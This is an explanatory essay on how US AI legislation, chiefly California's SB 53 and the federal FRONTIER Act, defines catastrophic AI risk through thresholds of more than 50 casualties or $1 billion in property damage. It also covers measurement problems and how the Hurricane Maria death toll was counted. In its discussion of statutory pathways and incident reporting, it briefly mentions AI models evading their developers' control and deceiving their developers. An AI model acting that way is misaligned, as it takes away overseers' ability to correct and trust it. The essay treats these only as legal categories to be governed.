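# Deaths and Economic Loss as Measures of Catastrophic AI Risk

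## What a numerical definition of catastrophic AI risk contains

In discussions of artificial intelligence, catastrophic risk usually means the chance that an advanced AI system will contribute to very large-scale harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. The phrase has no fixed threshold in general use, but several US laws and bills set one at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

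These texts are modeled on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, making it the first US state law written specifically for the safety of the most advanced AI models. A year earlier he had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, and then convened experts whose recommendations SB 53 is meant to put into practice. The law covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. It places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

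Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have since borrowed California's definition, in nearly the same words, for the *FRONTIER Act*, a House bill they introduced in July 2026. A separate federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, also largely follows the state definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### The definition, clause by clause

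Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if it is "foreseeable and material" and the possible harm is above either of two thresholds. The way a developer builds, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model must "materially contribute" to that harm. The harm must also arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three listed things.

The California Legislature did not define "foreseeable" or "material". Lawyers generally call a risk foreseeable if a reasonable person could anticipate it, and material if it is large enough to affect a decision. The statute attaches no probability to either word, so two developers could agree that a disaster has a one in 10,000 chance of happening this year and still disagree about whether the risk is material.

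The act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, unless this is mainly for development or evaluation. The definition of catastrophic risk also covers "development", "storage" and "use", so a model that exists only on the developer's own servers can pose a catastrophic risk too, for instance if thieves could copy it.

"Materially contribute" means that the model need not be the only or main cause of the harm. The act does not define this phrase or "single incident", so how large the model's part must be and where an incident begins and ends are open to dispute.

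The casualty test is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". The natural reading is that deaths and serious injuries count toward one total, so 10 deaths and 41 serious injuries would be enough, while 50 deaths alone would be one short. The act also doesn't define "serious injury".

The dollar test is more than $1 billion "in damage to, or loss of, property". Property may be tangible or intangible, so it could include data and software, but a separate section excludes any loss in the value of equity. A fall in share prices after an AI-run cyberattack would not count towards the billion, however steep. The wording also doesn't cover every kind of economic loss. It is less clear, for example, whether a city that loses a week of business has lost "property".

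Then come the listed pathways, the ways of causing harm that the definition names. The model must be doing at least one of these:

- providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, where the conduct is a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
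- evading the control of its developer or user.

The condition about human oversight applies only to the pathway for cyberattacks and crimes. The weapons pathway still applies when someone directs a model through every step of making a nerve agent. A criminal who closely directs a model through a cyberattack seems, on a plain reading, to fall outside the list, even if the attack destroys $2 billion of property. The FRONTIER Act would narrow this gap by adding "cyber" weapons to the weapons pathway. It would also replace "expert-level" assistance with assistance "that is not publicly available".

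The California text excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind, so a model that merely repeats a chemistry textbook poses no catastrophic risk in the legal sense. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The third is risk of harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This last exclusion adds little, because the definition already requires a material contribution.

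Some of this wording was added late. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the exclusions for public information, federal activity and equity value among the changes made in response to the bill's opponents.

### How the parts fit together

The casualty test and the dollar test are alternatives. A listed pathway is always required. If N is the number of people killed or seriously injured and D is the damage to property, the harm must satisfy

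(N > 50 or D > $1 billion) and at least one listed pathway,

all within a single incident.

Suppose a hospital system built on a frontier model recommends wrong doses and 60 patients die. Enough people have died, but the deaths fall outside the definition because the model has not helped with a weapon, committed anything like a crime or escaped anyone's control. Suppose instead that a model gives expert help with a nerve agent and the attack kills eight people. The definition covers that kind of help, but the attack falls outside it because there are too few casualties. An unsupervised model that destroys $1.2 billion of property in one cyberattack meets the definition even if no one is hurt.

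Published summaries often get this structure wrong. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* puts the harm test and the three pathways in one list joined by "or", so any unsupervised cyberattack, however small, would count as a catastrophic risk. It also gives the thresholds as "50 or more" and "at least $1 billion", where the statute uses "more than" both times. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* defines catastrophic risk as more than fifty deaths or more than a billion dollars in damages, leaving out serious injuries and the pathways. The synopsis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also reduces the test to deaths and dollars, although the same document later sets out the full text. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) link the harm to the pathways, but write "economic damages"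 where the act counts only property damage.

The misreading comes partly from the statute's grammar. The words "arising from a single incident" come directly after the dollar test, with no comma, so they and the pathways that follow could be read as applying only to that test. Any foreseeable and material risk of 51 deaths would then be catastrophic, whatever the model was doing. This reading is strained because it would leave the casualty test with no link to an incident. The FRONTIER Act puts commas around the dollar test, which makes it clearer that the incident and the pathways apply to both tests.

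### Harm, risk and capability

Harm, risk and capability are easy to confuse. Harm is an outcome, such as deaths or property loss. Risk is the chance of such an outcome. Capability is what a model can do, whether or not anyone ever uses it for that.

A model's ability to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus is a capability. The risk may be small if the developer keeps the model on a secured computer for a few vetted biologists. The same capability poses a much greater risk if the developer publishes the model for anyone to download. There is no harm in either case until somebody falls ill.

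SB 53 contains all three. Its definition describes a risk but measures the size of that risk by the harm that would follow. Large developers must explain how they set and assess thresholds for whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and how they reduce the risk when it does. Among other events, developers must report actual harm, which the law calls "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Earlier drafts defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, but the Legislature merged that definition into the definition of catastrophic risk.

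The word "threshold" needs the same care. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion are harm thresholds, amounts above which harm counts as catastrophic. A risk threshold joins such an amount to a probability, such as a one in 10,000 chance per year of an event that kills more than 50 people. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. SB 53 fixes the harm threshold and leaves large developers to set capability thresholds for themselves. It has no risk threshold in this sense, only the words "foreseeable and material" where a probability might have stood. (The FRONTIER Act does use the phrase "risk thresholds", but for the lines by which a developer judges capability.)

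Deaths and dollar losses are proxies, measurable substitutes for the catastrophic harm to society that lawmakers care about but cannot measure directly. Both can be counted, with some difficulty, and they usually rise when the larger harm does. But a proxy does not always track what it stands for. A society may suffer badly in ways that kill nobody, just as exam marks may go up while pupils learn less.

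SB 53 also uses computing power as a proxy for how dangerous a model is likely to be. Singer and Phillips-Robins illustrate the weakness of this proxy with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models fell below the computing threshold in 2025 even though US government tests indicated that they were far easier to hijack than comparable American ones. The act allows for such problems by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. The required review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, so the figures of 50 people and $1 billion will stand until the Legislature changes them. The FRONTIER Act would similarly let a federal official raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not the casualty and dollar figures.

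### Legal uses of the definition

A definition does nothing by itself. Its importance depends on the legal consequences that lawmakers attach to it, and these differ a good deal.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mainly determines what a developer must write about. Each large developer has to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which the act defines as its protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The framework need not cover dangers outside the definition, such as biased lending decisions. The definition also determines what large developers must cover in the risk assessments they summarise when they release a model, and in the confidential summaries about internal use that they send to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Safety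 frameworks and risk assessments recur across the laws and proposals compared in *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The FRONTIER Act would also require a framework, with a yearly outside audit. For the very largest developers, it would add a licensed verifier to judge whether safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

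The definition also helps determine which events developers must report. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the authorities, in California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Two of the four kinds of incident in SB 53 depend on the definition of catastrophic risk: actual harm from such a risk, and a model's deception of its developer that shows a materially increased risk. The other two are tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control. Both require that at least one person be killed or injured. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes the result as a government that can see a lot but act only on large events.

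A third use of the definition is to protect whistleblowers. SB 53 repeats it in California's Labor Code, with "foundation model" in place of "frontier model", so the protection also applies to a frontier developer's smaller general-purpose models. The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for disclosing information to certain authorities or colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe the information shows a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. An employee therefore does not have to prove that more than 50 people would have been hurt. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no comparable protection in the FRONTIER Act.

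Penalties depend only partly on the definition. California may fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for failing to publish a required document or report an incident, making a false statement, or breaking its own framework. Causing a catastrophe is not a listed violation, and the size of the fine does not depend on the casualty or dollar figures. Under the FRONTIER Act, the definition does affect the maximum penalty, which is ordinarily $1 million per violation per day but rises to $10 million for violating an emergency order based on an "imminent catastrophic risk". Wilfully violating such an order would be a crime.

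Those emergency orders are the strongest use, because they let a government block a model. SB 53 contains no such power. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending", which seems a loose test if read literally, because a risk can be present today even if any harm is years away. The loose wording matters more here than it would in a law about publishing documents, because an order could force a company to switch off its main product.

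Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also wants a blocking power. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition in line with SB 53, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for legal authority to "block or deter" the release of models that pose such risks. The company then took a draft bill to lawmakers. According to Politico's account in The Business Times, *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the bill would allow a block if a model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from human control. Officials would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports. The draft also covers frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers.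 The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, instead directly prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

Definitions of catastrophic risk also help decide which government may regulate. SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 that deal specifically with how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would similarly bar states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for such risks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan released a revised summary of the bill on 19 November 2026 that would let stricter state laws survive, but she did not release the full text. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*,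 add that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

Lawmakers could attach all these consequences to a phrase with no numbers in it. OpenAI has proposed federal rules in which the provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability depend on the term "severe risk". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the proposal for leaving that term undefined, and compares another of its terms, "critical safety incident", with a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed that law, the incidents that companies must report still had no settled definition.

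## Why lawmakers and developers prefer measurable criteria

Legal scholars call a figure such as "more than 50 people" a rule and a phrase such as "severe risk" a standard. In traffic law, "65 miles per hour" is a rule and "a reasonable speed" is a standard. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, but they leave a court or an official to decide afterwards what a standard required.

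Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice between them largely as a question of cost. Rules usually cost more to create, because lawmakers have to settle the details in advance. Standards usually cost more to use, because everyone who wants to obey one must work out what it requires, and so must every court that applies it. A rule therefore pays for itself if people use it often enough. Suppose a rule costs R to write and r each time someone applies it, while a standard costs S to write and s to apply. Over n uses, the rule is cheaper if

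R + nr < S + ns.

A numerical definition of catastrophe can be useful even though courts will seldom have to decide whether a disaster killed enough people to meet it, because developers have to use the definition much more often. Under SB 53, each large developer applies it whenever it releases a new frontier model and in its regular reports on internal use.

Kaplow separates the question of how detailed a law should be from whether lawmakers should settle its content in advance. Lawmakers set both speed limits and tax codes in advance, but a tax code is far more complicated. Simple rules are easy to follow, but they cover some cases they should leave out and miss others they should cover. For example, an attack that burns down $1.1 billion worth of empty warehouses is large enough to count as catastrophic under SB 53, while an attack whose only harm is killing 45 people is not.

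### Fair notice

Fair notice is the principle that people should be able to find out what the law requires before it punishes them. Kaplow adds the practical reason that people are more likely to follow the law if they can easily learn how it applies to their plans. The technology industry made a similar point against SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. In a letter asking for the veto, the software and consumer electronics trade associations SIIA and CTA (2024) complained of "perpetually uncertain liability".

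Developers want to know in advance which risks a law covers, and a numerical threshold helps them work that out. If the worst a model could do is help a thief steal $10 million from a bank, its developer knows that SB 53's duties on catastrophic risk do not cover that danger. If the law used a word like "severe" instead, the company's lawyers would have to guess whether the theft qualified.

The number helps less with larger dangers, because a developer can't measure how many people its model might help to kill the way a driver can read a speedometer. It has to estimate, and then decide whether the risk is "foreseeable and material". That phrase is a standard, as is "materially contribute". SB 53 thus sets a rule for the size of the harm and uses standards for everything else. A developer can learn from the act how bad an outcome must be, but not how likely it must be or which precautions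 would be enough.

### Limits on official discretion

Numerical thresholds also limit what officials can do. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill referred only to "a serious danger to the public", a Secretary might use the power against a chatbot whose political answers the administration disliked. The bill's thresholds and listed pathways would make such an order hard to defend at a hearing.

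The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* that political and social pressures, rather than the success of counting in physics and chemistry, produced much of the demand for quantitative rigour in government. The book's longest case study is cost-benefit analysis, which the US Army Corps of Engineers developed to justify dams and canals.

*Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) describes how this happened. From 1936, federal law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before the government could authorise it. Electricity companies disliked competition from public dams, and railways disliked competition from public waterways. Both sent representatives to congressional hearings, where they made the Corps explain how it had estimated future freight and which interest rates it had assumed. They rarely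 won, but the engineers now had to spell out their methods instead of simply appealing to their own judgment. In a later essay, Porter stresses that the engineers took up the new accounting reluctantly.

AI developers face distrust too. A company that promises to stop when a model becomes "too dangerous" is asking the public to trust its judgment when it could earn a great deal by continuing. If it names a figure in advance, outsiders can at least hold it to that figure.

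It is less clear how much the figure constrains anyone. Porter points out that rules never enforce themselves, and that accountants make many unstated judgments in calculations that look routine. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to make such judgments about probability, because the bill requires finding a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage but sets no minimum probability. The thresholds would stop a Secretary from acting over a small harm, but they would do much less to prevent action based on weak evidence of a large one.

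### Comparison across unlike hazards

Deaths and economic losses give experts with different training a shared scale for hazards that have little in common, such as a nerve agent and a cyberattack on a bank. A legislature can also use these measures to cover several hazards with one definition, instead of writing a separate test of seriousness for each.

People who share a measure also need a shared method of calculating it. In the late 1930s, the Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. The Corps was responsible for flood control and the Bureau for irrigation, and a presidential directive made the choice depend on which purpose would bring the greater benefits. But each agency calculated benefits in its own way, and according to Porter their results contradicted each other. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt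 backed the Bureau, and the fight went on for more than a decade. To avoid similar fights, the government moved towards uniform methods and brought in economists to apply them.

SB 53 sets the units for measuring catastrophic harm but does not prescribe a method for estimating it. Two developers assessing the risk of a cyberattack that destroys more than $1 billion of property could both follow the act and still reach opposite conclusions, because they used quite different assumptions about which computers would fail and what they were worth.

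### Agreement between assessors

Social scientists call a measure reliable to the extent that different people who apply it to the same case get the same result, and valid to the extent that it measures what it is supposed to. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies both ideas to the policies in which developers explain when they will add safeguards or stop.

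Kasirzadeh's method is to treat such a policy as a measurement model, which links something that nobody can observe to data that people can observe. Nobody can observe a prisoner's risk of reoffending, for example, so statisticians estimate it from things like criminal history and drug use. The main case in the paper is the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. Here the thing that nobody can observe is catastrophic risk. The observable data include:

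- what the model can do, including its performance on tasks related to weapons;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous behaviour out of the model;
- how the company stores the model and makes it available.

Anthropic used this evidence to assign each model an "AI Safety Level", and a higher level required stricter safeguards. The company was to repeat its evaluations during training after each fourfold increase in the computing power used. In Kasirzadeh's terms, the levels are valid if they reflect the real risk, and reliable if different evaluators would assign the same level.

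The policy gave "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" as an example of the catastrophe Anthropic wanted to avoid, but the evidence came from tests, not from counting deaths. A number can therefore help assessors agree on what they are worried about without helping them agree on whether a particular model could cause it. Kasirzadeh notes that red-teaming depends heavily on the testers' skill and creativity, so one team may find a danger that another misses.

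Validity is even harder to check, because developers have no series of AI catastrophes to compare with their test results, whereas statisticians can compare their predictions about prisoners with what the prisoners later do. Kasirzadeh also objects that the policy's definition of catastrophe leaves out harm that several models cause together or that one model causes indirectly, and that its figures lack a clear justification.

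A definition can be highly reliable and still have low validity. If a law counted only the deaths doctors confirmed within 24 hours of an attack, different assessors would nearly always reach the same total. But if someone released a virus that took a week to kill its first victim and eventually killed 100,000 people, that total would be zero. Counting deaths over two years could improve the law's validity, but assessors would agree less often because they would have to decide which deaths the virus caused. Lawmakers who choose a measure mainly because it is easy to agree on may end up with something like the 24-hour rule.

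### Harm and conduct

The main objection to casualty and dollar thresholds is that they measure harm rather than the developer's conduct. Suppose two companies release equally capable models with equally poor safeguards. A terrorist uses one model to kill 200 people, and nobody misuses the other. A casualty threshold would count deaths against only one company, though both behaved the same way. A foreign intelligence service could also steal a model from a company that did nearly everything right and use it in an attack that causes enormous harm.

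SB 53 avoids part of this problem because most of its duties apply before any harm occurs, so both careless companies would have to assess their models. But the number still doesn't measure the quality of either assessment.

In States Newsroom's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025), Paul Lekas of SIIA said that SB 53 was "untethered to measurable standards" and criticised its "vague disclosure and reporting mandates". The bill had numerical thresholds for casualties, damage, computing power and revenue, but his criticism of the disclosure rules was fair. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. The bill sets no minimum number of tests, no pass mark and no maximum acceptable probability of disaster. Its figures of 50 people and $1 billion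 determine which disasters a developer must consider, while Lekas wanted a measure of whether the developer has done enough about them.

The word "standard" adds to the confusion. Lekas seems to have meant a technical benchmark that a company can check itself against, which Kaplow would call a rule.

The trade association CCIA made a similar complaint about New York's RAISE Act. The first version of the bill defined critical harm as more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. But CCIA objected that the bill required safeguards "without any criteria for what an appropriate safeguard is".

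A measure of conduct might be the share of dangerous requests a model refuses, or the number of days a company takes to fix a known weakness. One California bill has tried to encourage such measures. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*, an analysis of an early version of the bill, describes a scheme in which organisations would apply to the state for a role in overseeing AI developers. The state would judge applicants partly on their plans for "measurable standards" of how well developers reduce risks.

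Parts of the industry do not want such standards yet either. BSA (2026), another software trade association, said in August that SB 813 and a related bill would create a California auditing and standards regime too early. SIIA itself had argued against SB 1047 partly because, according to its *Will this California bill to regulate AI protect consumers or gut tech?*, there were "no universally accepted technical standards" for measuring and reducing the risks. If that is true, legislators could hardly have written such standards into SB 53. Lekas describes the bill accurately, but his argument against passing it is mostly an argument for waiting.

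Defenders of harm thresholds can reply that lawmakers are able to settle these now. A legislature can decide that 51 deaths in one attack would be a catastrophe without knowing which safeguards will work on future models. A pass mark on a test from 2025 might be useless by 2027. But leaving the safeguards open also means that a developer can write a weak framework, publish it, follow it, and apparently comply with SB 53.

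### A narrow scope that can win votes

A high numerical threshold can also make a bill easier to pass by keeping most of the divisive subjects out of it. Legislators disagree about whether and how to regulate AI's effects on jobs, copyright or political debate, but few of them want to defend a model that helps someone kill more than 50 people. In the FRONTIER Act announcement carried by Capitol Releases, one congressman called the bill imperfect but said Congress needed one "that can actually pass".

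California's experience gives this argument only modest support. SB 1047 also had a narrow subject. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as the first state or national bill to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models, but it was still highly controversial, partly because it would have created new liability for developers. According to States Newsroom, Newsom said he vetoed the bill partly because it would impose strict requirements on large systems even for their simplest tasks, and because smaller models might be just as dangerous. Changing the bill's casualty figure would not have resolved either objection.

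SB 53 kept the focus on catastrophes but required much less of developers. Amendments removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none. In September 2025, the Assembly committee still listed two industry groups as opposed and three more as opposed unless the bill was amended, but warned that some groups' positions might not reflect the latest amendments. The lighter duties probably did more to get the bill signed than its numerical thresholds for deaths and economic loss.

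### What people can bend

People who gain or lose by a number have a reason to influence it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A measure is useful because it normally rises and falls with the thing people care about. Once people have a reason to change the measure, they look for the easiest way to do so, which may leave the thing itself unchanged or make it worse. In an example from Porter's later essay, Donald Trump realised during the Covid-19 pandemic that he could lower the number of recorded cases by testing fewer people. Actual infections might then rise, because carriers who did not know they had the virus could go on spreading it.

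A death toll is much harder to manipulate, because deaths leave bodies, medical records and grieving families, none of which a developer controls. Officials record causes of death in different ways, but reporting 500 deaths as 50 would require an implausibly large cover-up.

Most of SB 53's duties, however, depend on the developer's own forecast of deaths that have not happened. A company that wants a low forecast can assume that terrorists are clumsy, that laboratories will refuse suspicious orders and that doctors will contain an outbreak quickly. Each assumption may be defensible, but together they may lower the estimate from 500 casualties to 30. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might not prevent this, because it exempts statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances. *In Numbers We Trust*, published in Issues in Science and Technology,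 warns that the results of a quantitative analysis become meaningless when the uncertainties in its inputs are hidden.

People can also disagree about what counts as a single incident. If a model carries out a hacking campaign that destroys $3 billion of property over a month, its developer might describe the campaign as six separate $500 million attacks, none of which would meet the dollar threshold.

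Companies can also try to move the threshold. Kasirzadeh warns that a developer might argue for a higher death-toll threshold so that its system falls into a lower risk class. The effect is similar to that of Goodhart's law, although the threshold changes and the measure stays the same. Developers would have to persuade legislators to change the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but SB 53 lets them set their own capability thresholds.

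Vague standards would not remove these temptations. Porter asks what would happen if a government abolished its tax rules and told citizens to contribute their fair share. People would dwell on their hardships and the good they had already done for society. Accountants make a living by finding and stretching loopholes in detailed tax codes, but the alternative is to trust everyone's public spirit or let officials decide what each person owes. Taxpayers would soon suspect those officials of abusing their power.

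Much the same would happen if a law on AI prohibited only "unreasonable" risks. A developer would argue that its precautions were reasonable and that better ones would have been ruinously expensive. Regulators would find this hard to dispute because the developer knows its own costs much better than they do. A numerical threshold at least makes some attempts to bend the rules easier to spot. If a developer forecasts 30 casualties, an outsider can ask which assumptions kept the figure below 50, and how it would change if the terrorists were more competent. But outsiders need to see the forecast to do this, and SB 53 only requires developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments. It also lets them redact parts of the summary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

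## How deaths, injuries and economic losses are counted

Two people can forecast the same attack and reach different casualty totals because they count deaths differently. One may include only people who die on the first night of a blackout, while the other also includes patients who die months later because their clinic never reopened. SB 53 has no rule for choosing between these methods.

### Direct, attributed and excess deaths

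The simplest death toll is a direct count of the people the event itself kills. *Excess deaths and Hurricane María* (Spagat and van Weezel, 2020) gives the example of a man who dies when a hurricane blows a tree onto him. Such deaths are fairly easy to identify, but they may be only a small part of the deaths the event causes.

An attributed count adds deaths that a doctor or medical examiner blames on the event's consequences. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention lets examiners attribute a death to a hurricane if unsafe conditions led to an injury, an illness or the loss of necessary medical care (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018, *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*). Someone has to make that judgment for each death. Rivera and Rolke (2019), in *Modeling Excess Deaths After a Natural Disaster with Application to Hurricane Maria*, give the example of a fatal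 heart attack a week after a storm. The stress of the aftermath may have caused it, or it may have been about to happen anyway.

Excess mortality avoids these individual judgments. Researchers take the number of deaths in a period and subtract the number they would have expected without the event:

excess deaths = recorded deaths − expected deaths.

Figures in Rolke (2020), *So, how many did die due to Maria?*, illustrate the simplest form of the method. In the first 19 days of September 2017, before Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico, 1,582 people died there, or about 83 a day. At that rate, about 3,497 people would have died over the next 42 days. The registry recorded 4,319 deaths, which is 822 more.

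The method compares recorded deaths, which anyone can check, with expected deaths, which nobody can observe. It also can't identify which 822 people would otherwise have lived, though a casualty threshold requires only the total. Spagat and van Weezel think it misguided to try to list everyone the hurricane killed, because too many cases would be ambiguous. But a bereaved family may still need to know whether the hurricane caused their relative's death, because, as Rivera and Rolke note, the family's eligibility for federal disaster aid depends on the cause of death.

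### Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria made landfall on 20 September 2017. It caused about $90 billion in damage, and the official death toll was 64. According to Kishore and colleagues, the average household went 84 days without electricity and 68 days without water between landfall and the end of the year.

That toll was an attributed count, and in principle it included indirect deaths. But the Institute of Forensic Sciences had to confirm each death, so somebody had to bring the body to San Juan or an examiner had to travel to see it. *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico* also blames a lack of awareness of how to certify deaths after a disaster. Rivera and Rolke cite reports that, as bodies piled up in the morgues, hundreds were cremated without a proper examination.

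In early 2018, Kishore and colleagues used a household survey, rather than official records, to estimate how many people had died after Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico. They visited 3,299 randomly chosen households and asked who had lived there, moved or died in 2017. Among about 9,500 people, 38 had died in the 102 days from the hurricane to the end of the year. This is an annual rate of 14.3 deaths per 1,000 people, 62% above the official rate for the same months of 2016. Applying the difference to the whole island gave an estimate of 4,645 excess deaths, with a 95% confidence interval of 793 to 8,498.

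The interval is so wide because deaths are rare and the survey found few of them (Harvard FXB Center, 2018). At the 2016 rate, 23 or 24 people in the sample would have died anyway. The estimate therefore depends on about 15 additional deaths, each representing roughly 320 across the island. If the interviewers had heard of four fewer deaths, the estimate would have dropped by almost 1,300. The survey also missed people who had lived alone and died, because nobody was left in the household to interview. Correcting for this raised the estimate to 5,740, with an interval of 1,506 to 9,889.

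The survey was widely publicized and seems to have led the government to release more of its death records. Researchers who used these records got lower figures. Spagat and van Weezel fitted a statistical model to monthly deaths from 2010 to 2016 and used it to predict each month of 2017. They found 910 excess deaths in September and October, with an interval of 440 to 1,390, and much weaker evidence of excess deaths in November and December. They also tested the model on the months before the hurricane, when it should have found almost no excess deaths. It passed this test from February to August, but in January 302 more people than average had died.

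Santos-Lozada and Howard (2018) also used monthly records in *Use of death counts from vital statistics to calculate excess deaths*. Science News' *Hurricane Maria's death toll in Puerto Rico topped 1,100* reported their estimate of 1,139 excess deaths through the end of December.

Neither method accounted for the people who fled Puerto Rico. Between September and January, 145,623 more air passengers left than arrived. A smaller population should have fewer deaths, so the same number of recorded deaths implies a larger excess. Rivera and Rolke adjusted for this and estimated 1,318 excess deaths by the end of the year. Without the adjustment, their model showed no effect in December.

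The adjustment mattered even more in the government-commissioned study. *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria* (Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues, 2018) estimated 1,191 excess deaths from September to February if the population had followed census estimates, and 2,975 after allowing for the exodus. The government adopted 2,975 as its official death toll.

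| Estimate | Period | Method | Excess deaths (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early estimate in Rolke | 20 Sept to 31 Oct | Daily deaths before and after landfall | 822 (605 to 1,039) |
| Spagat and van Weezel | Sept and Oct | Monthly records, compared with 2010–16 | 910 (440 to 1,390) |
| Santos-Lozada and Howard | 20 Sept to Dec | Monthly records, compared with earlier years | 1,139 (1,006 to 1,272) |
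| Rivera and Rolke | 20 Sept to 31 Dec | Daily records, adjusted for air travel | 1,318 (1,069 to 1,568) |
| Kishore and colleagues | 20 Sept to 31 Dec | Household survey | 4,645 (793 to 8,498) |
| Santos-Burgoa and colleagues, census population | Sept to Feb | Death records | 1,191 (836 to 1,544) |
| Santos-Burgoa and colleagues, allowing for departures | Sept to Feb | Death records | 2,975 (2,658 to 3,290) |

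The last two intervals don't overlap, even though they come from the same team and the same recorded deaths. A confidence interval of this kind covers random variation, assuming the rest of the model is right, but not the chance that the population figure is wrong. A reader who saw only "2,658 to 3,290" would think the toll was much more certain than it was.

Rolke, who had published lower estimates, disputes the official figure. He argues that an error in the airline data added about 300 deaths. He also says the model's expected death count for December 2017 was too low, at 2,318 compared with 2,854 actual deaths in December 2016. The population would have had to shrink by about 20% to explain that drop, but he and Rivera estimated that it had shrunk by about 6.5%. These objections come from slides rather than a peer-reviewed reply, but they look serious.

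The lowest figures are probably wrong too, at least for the full six months. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) compared death certificates from mid-September 2017 to the end of March 2018 with those from the same dates a year earlier. It found 1,650 more deaths, even though the island's population had fallen. The earlier period also included the unusually deadly January of 2017, which makes the increase look smaller.

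Even the original toll of 64 is more than 50, so a disaster of Maria's size would be large enough to count under SB 53 by any of these methods. The method matters much more for smaller events. In a disaster a tenth as deadly, examiners working as they did in Puerto Rico might certify six deaths, while the estimates based on death records would imply between 80 and 300. Excess mortality could not settle the matter, because 51 additional deaths would fall within the usual variation. Between 2010 and 2016, the number of deaths in Puerto Rico each September had a standard deviation of 94.

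Whether a count includes indirect deaths would matter a lot for a cyberattack that cut off a region's electricity for weeks, but not for a bomb or a nerve agent, whose victims doctors can mostly identify. In Kishore and colleagues' survey of households in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, relatives attributed about a third of the deaths after the storm to delayed or interrupted medical care, and fewer than one in ten directly to the storm. Almost 10% of households had trouble with breathing equipment that needed electricity.

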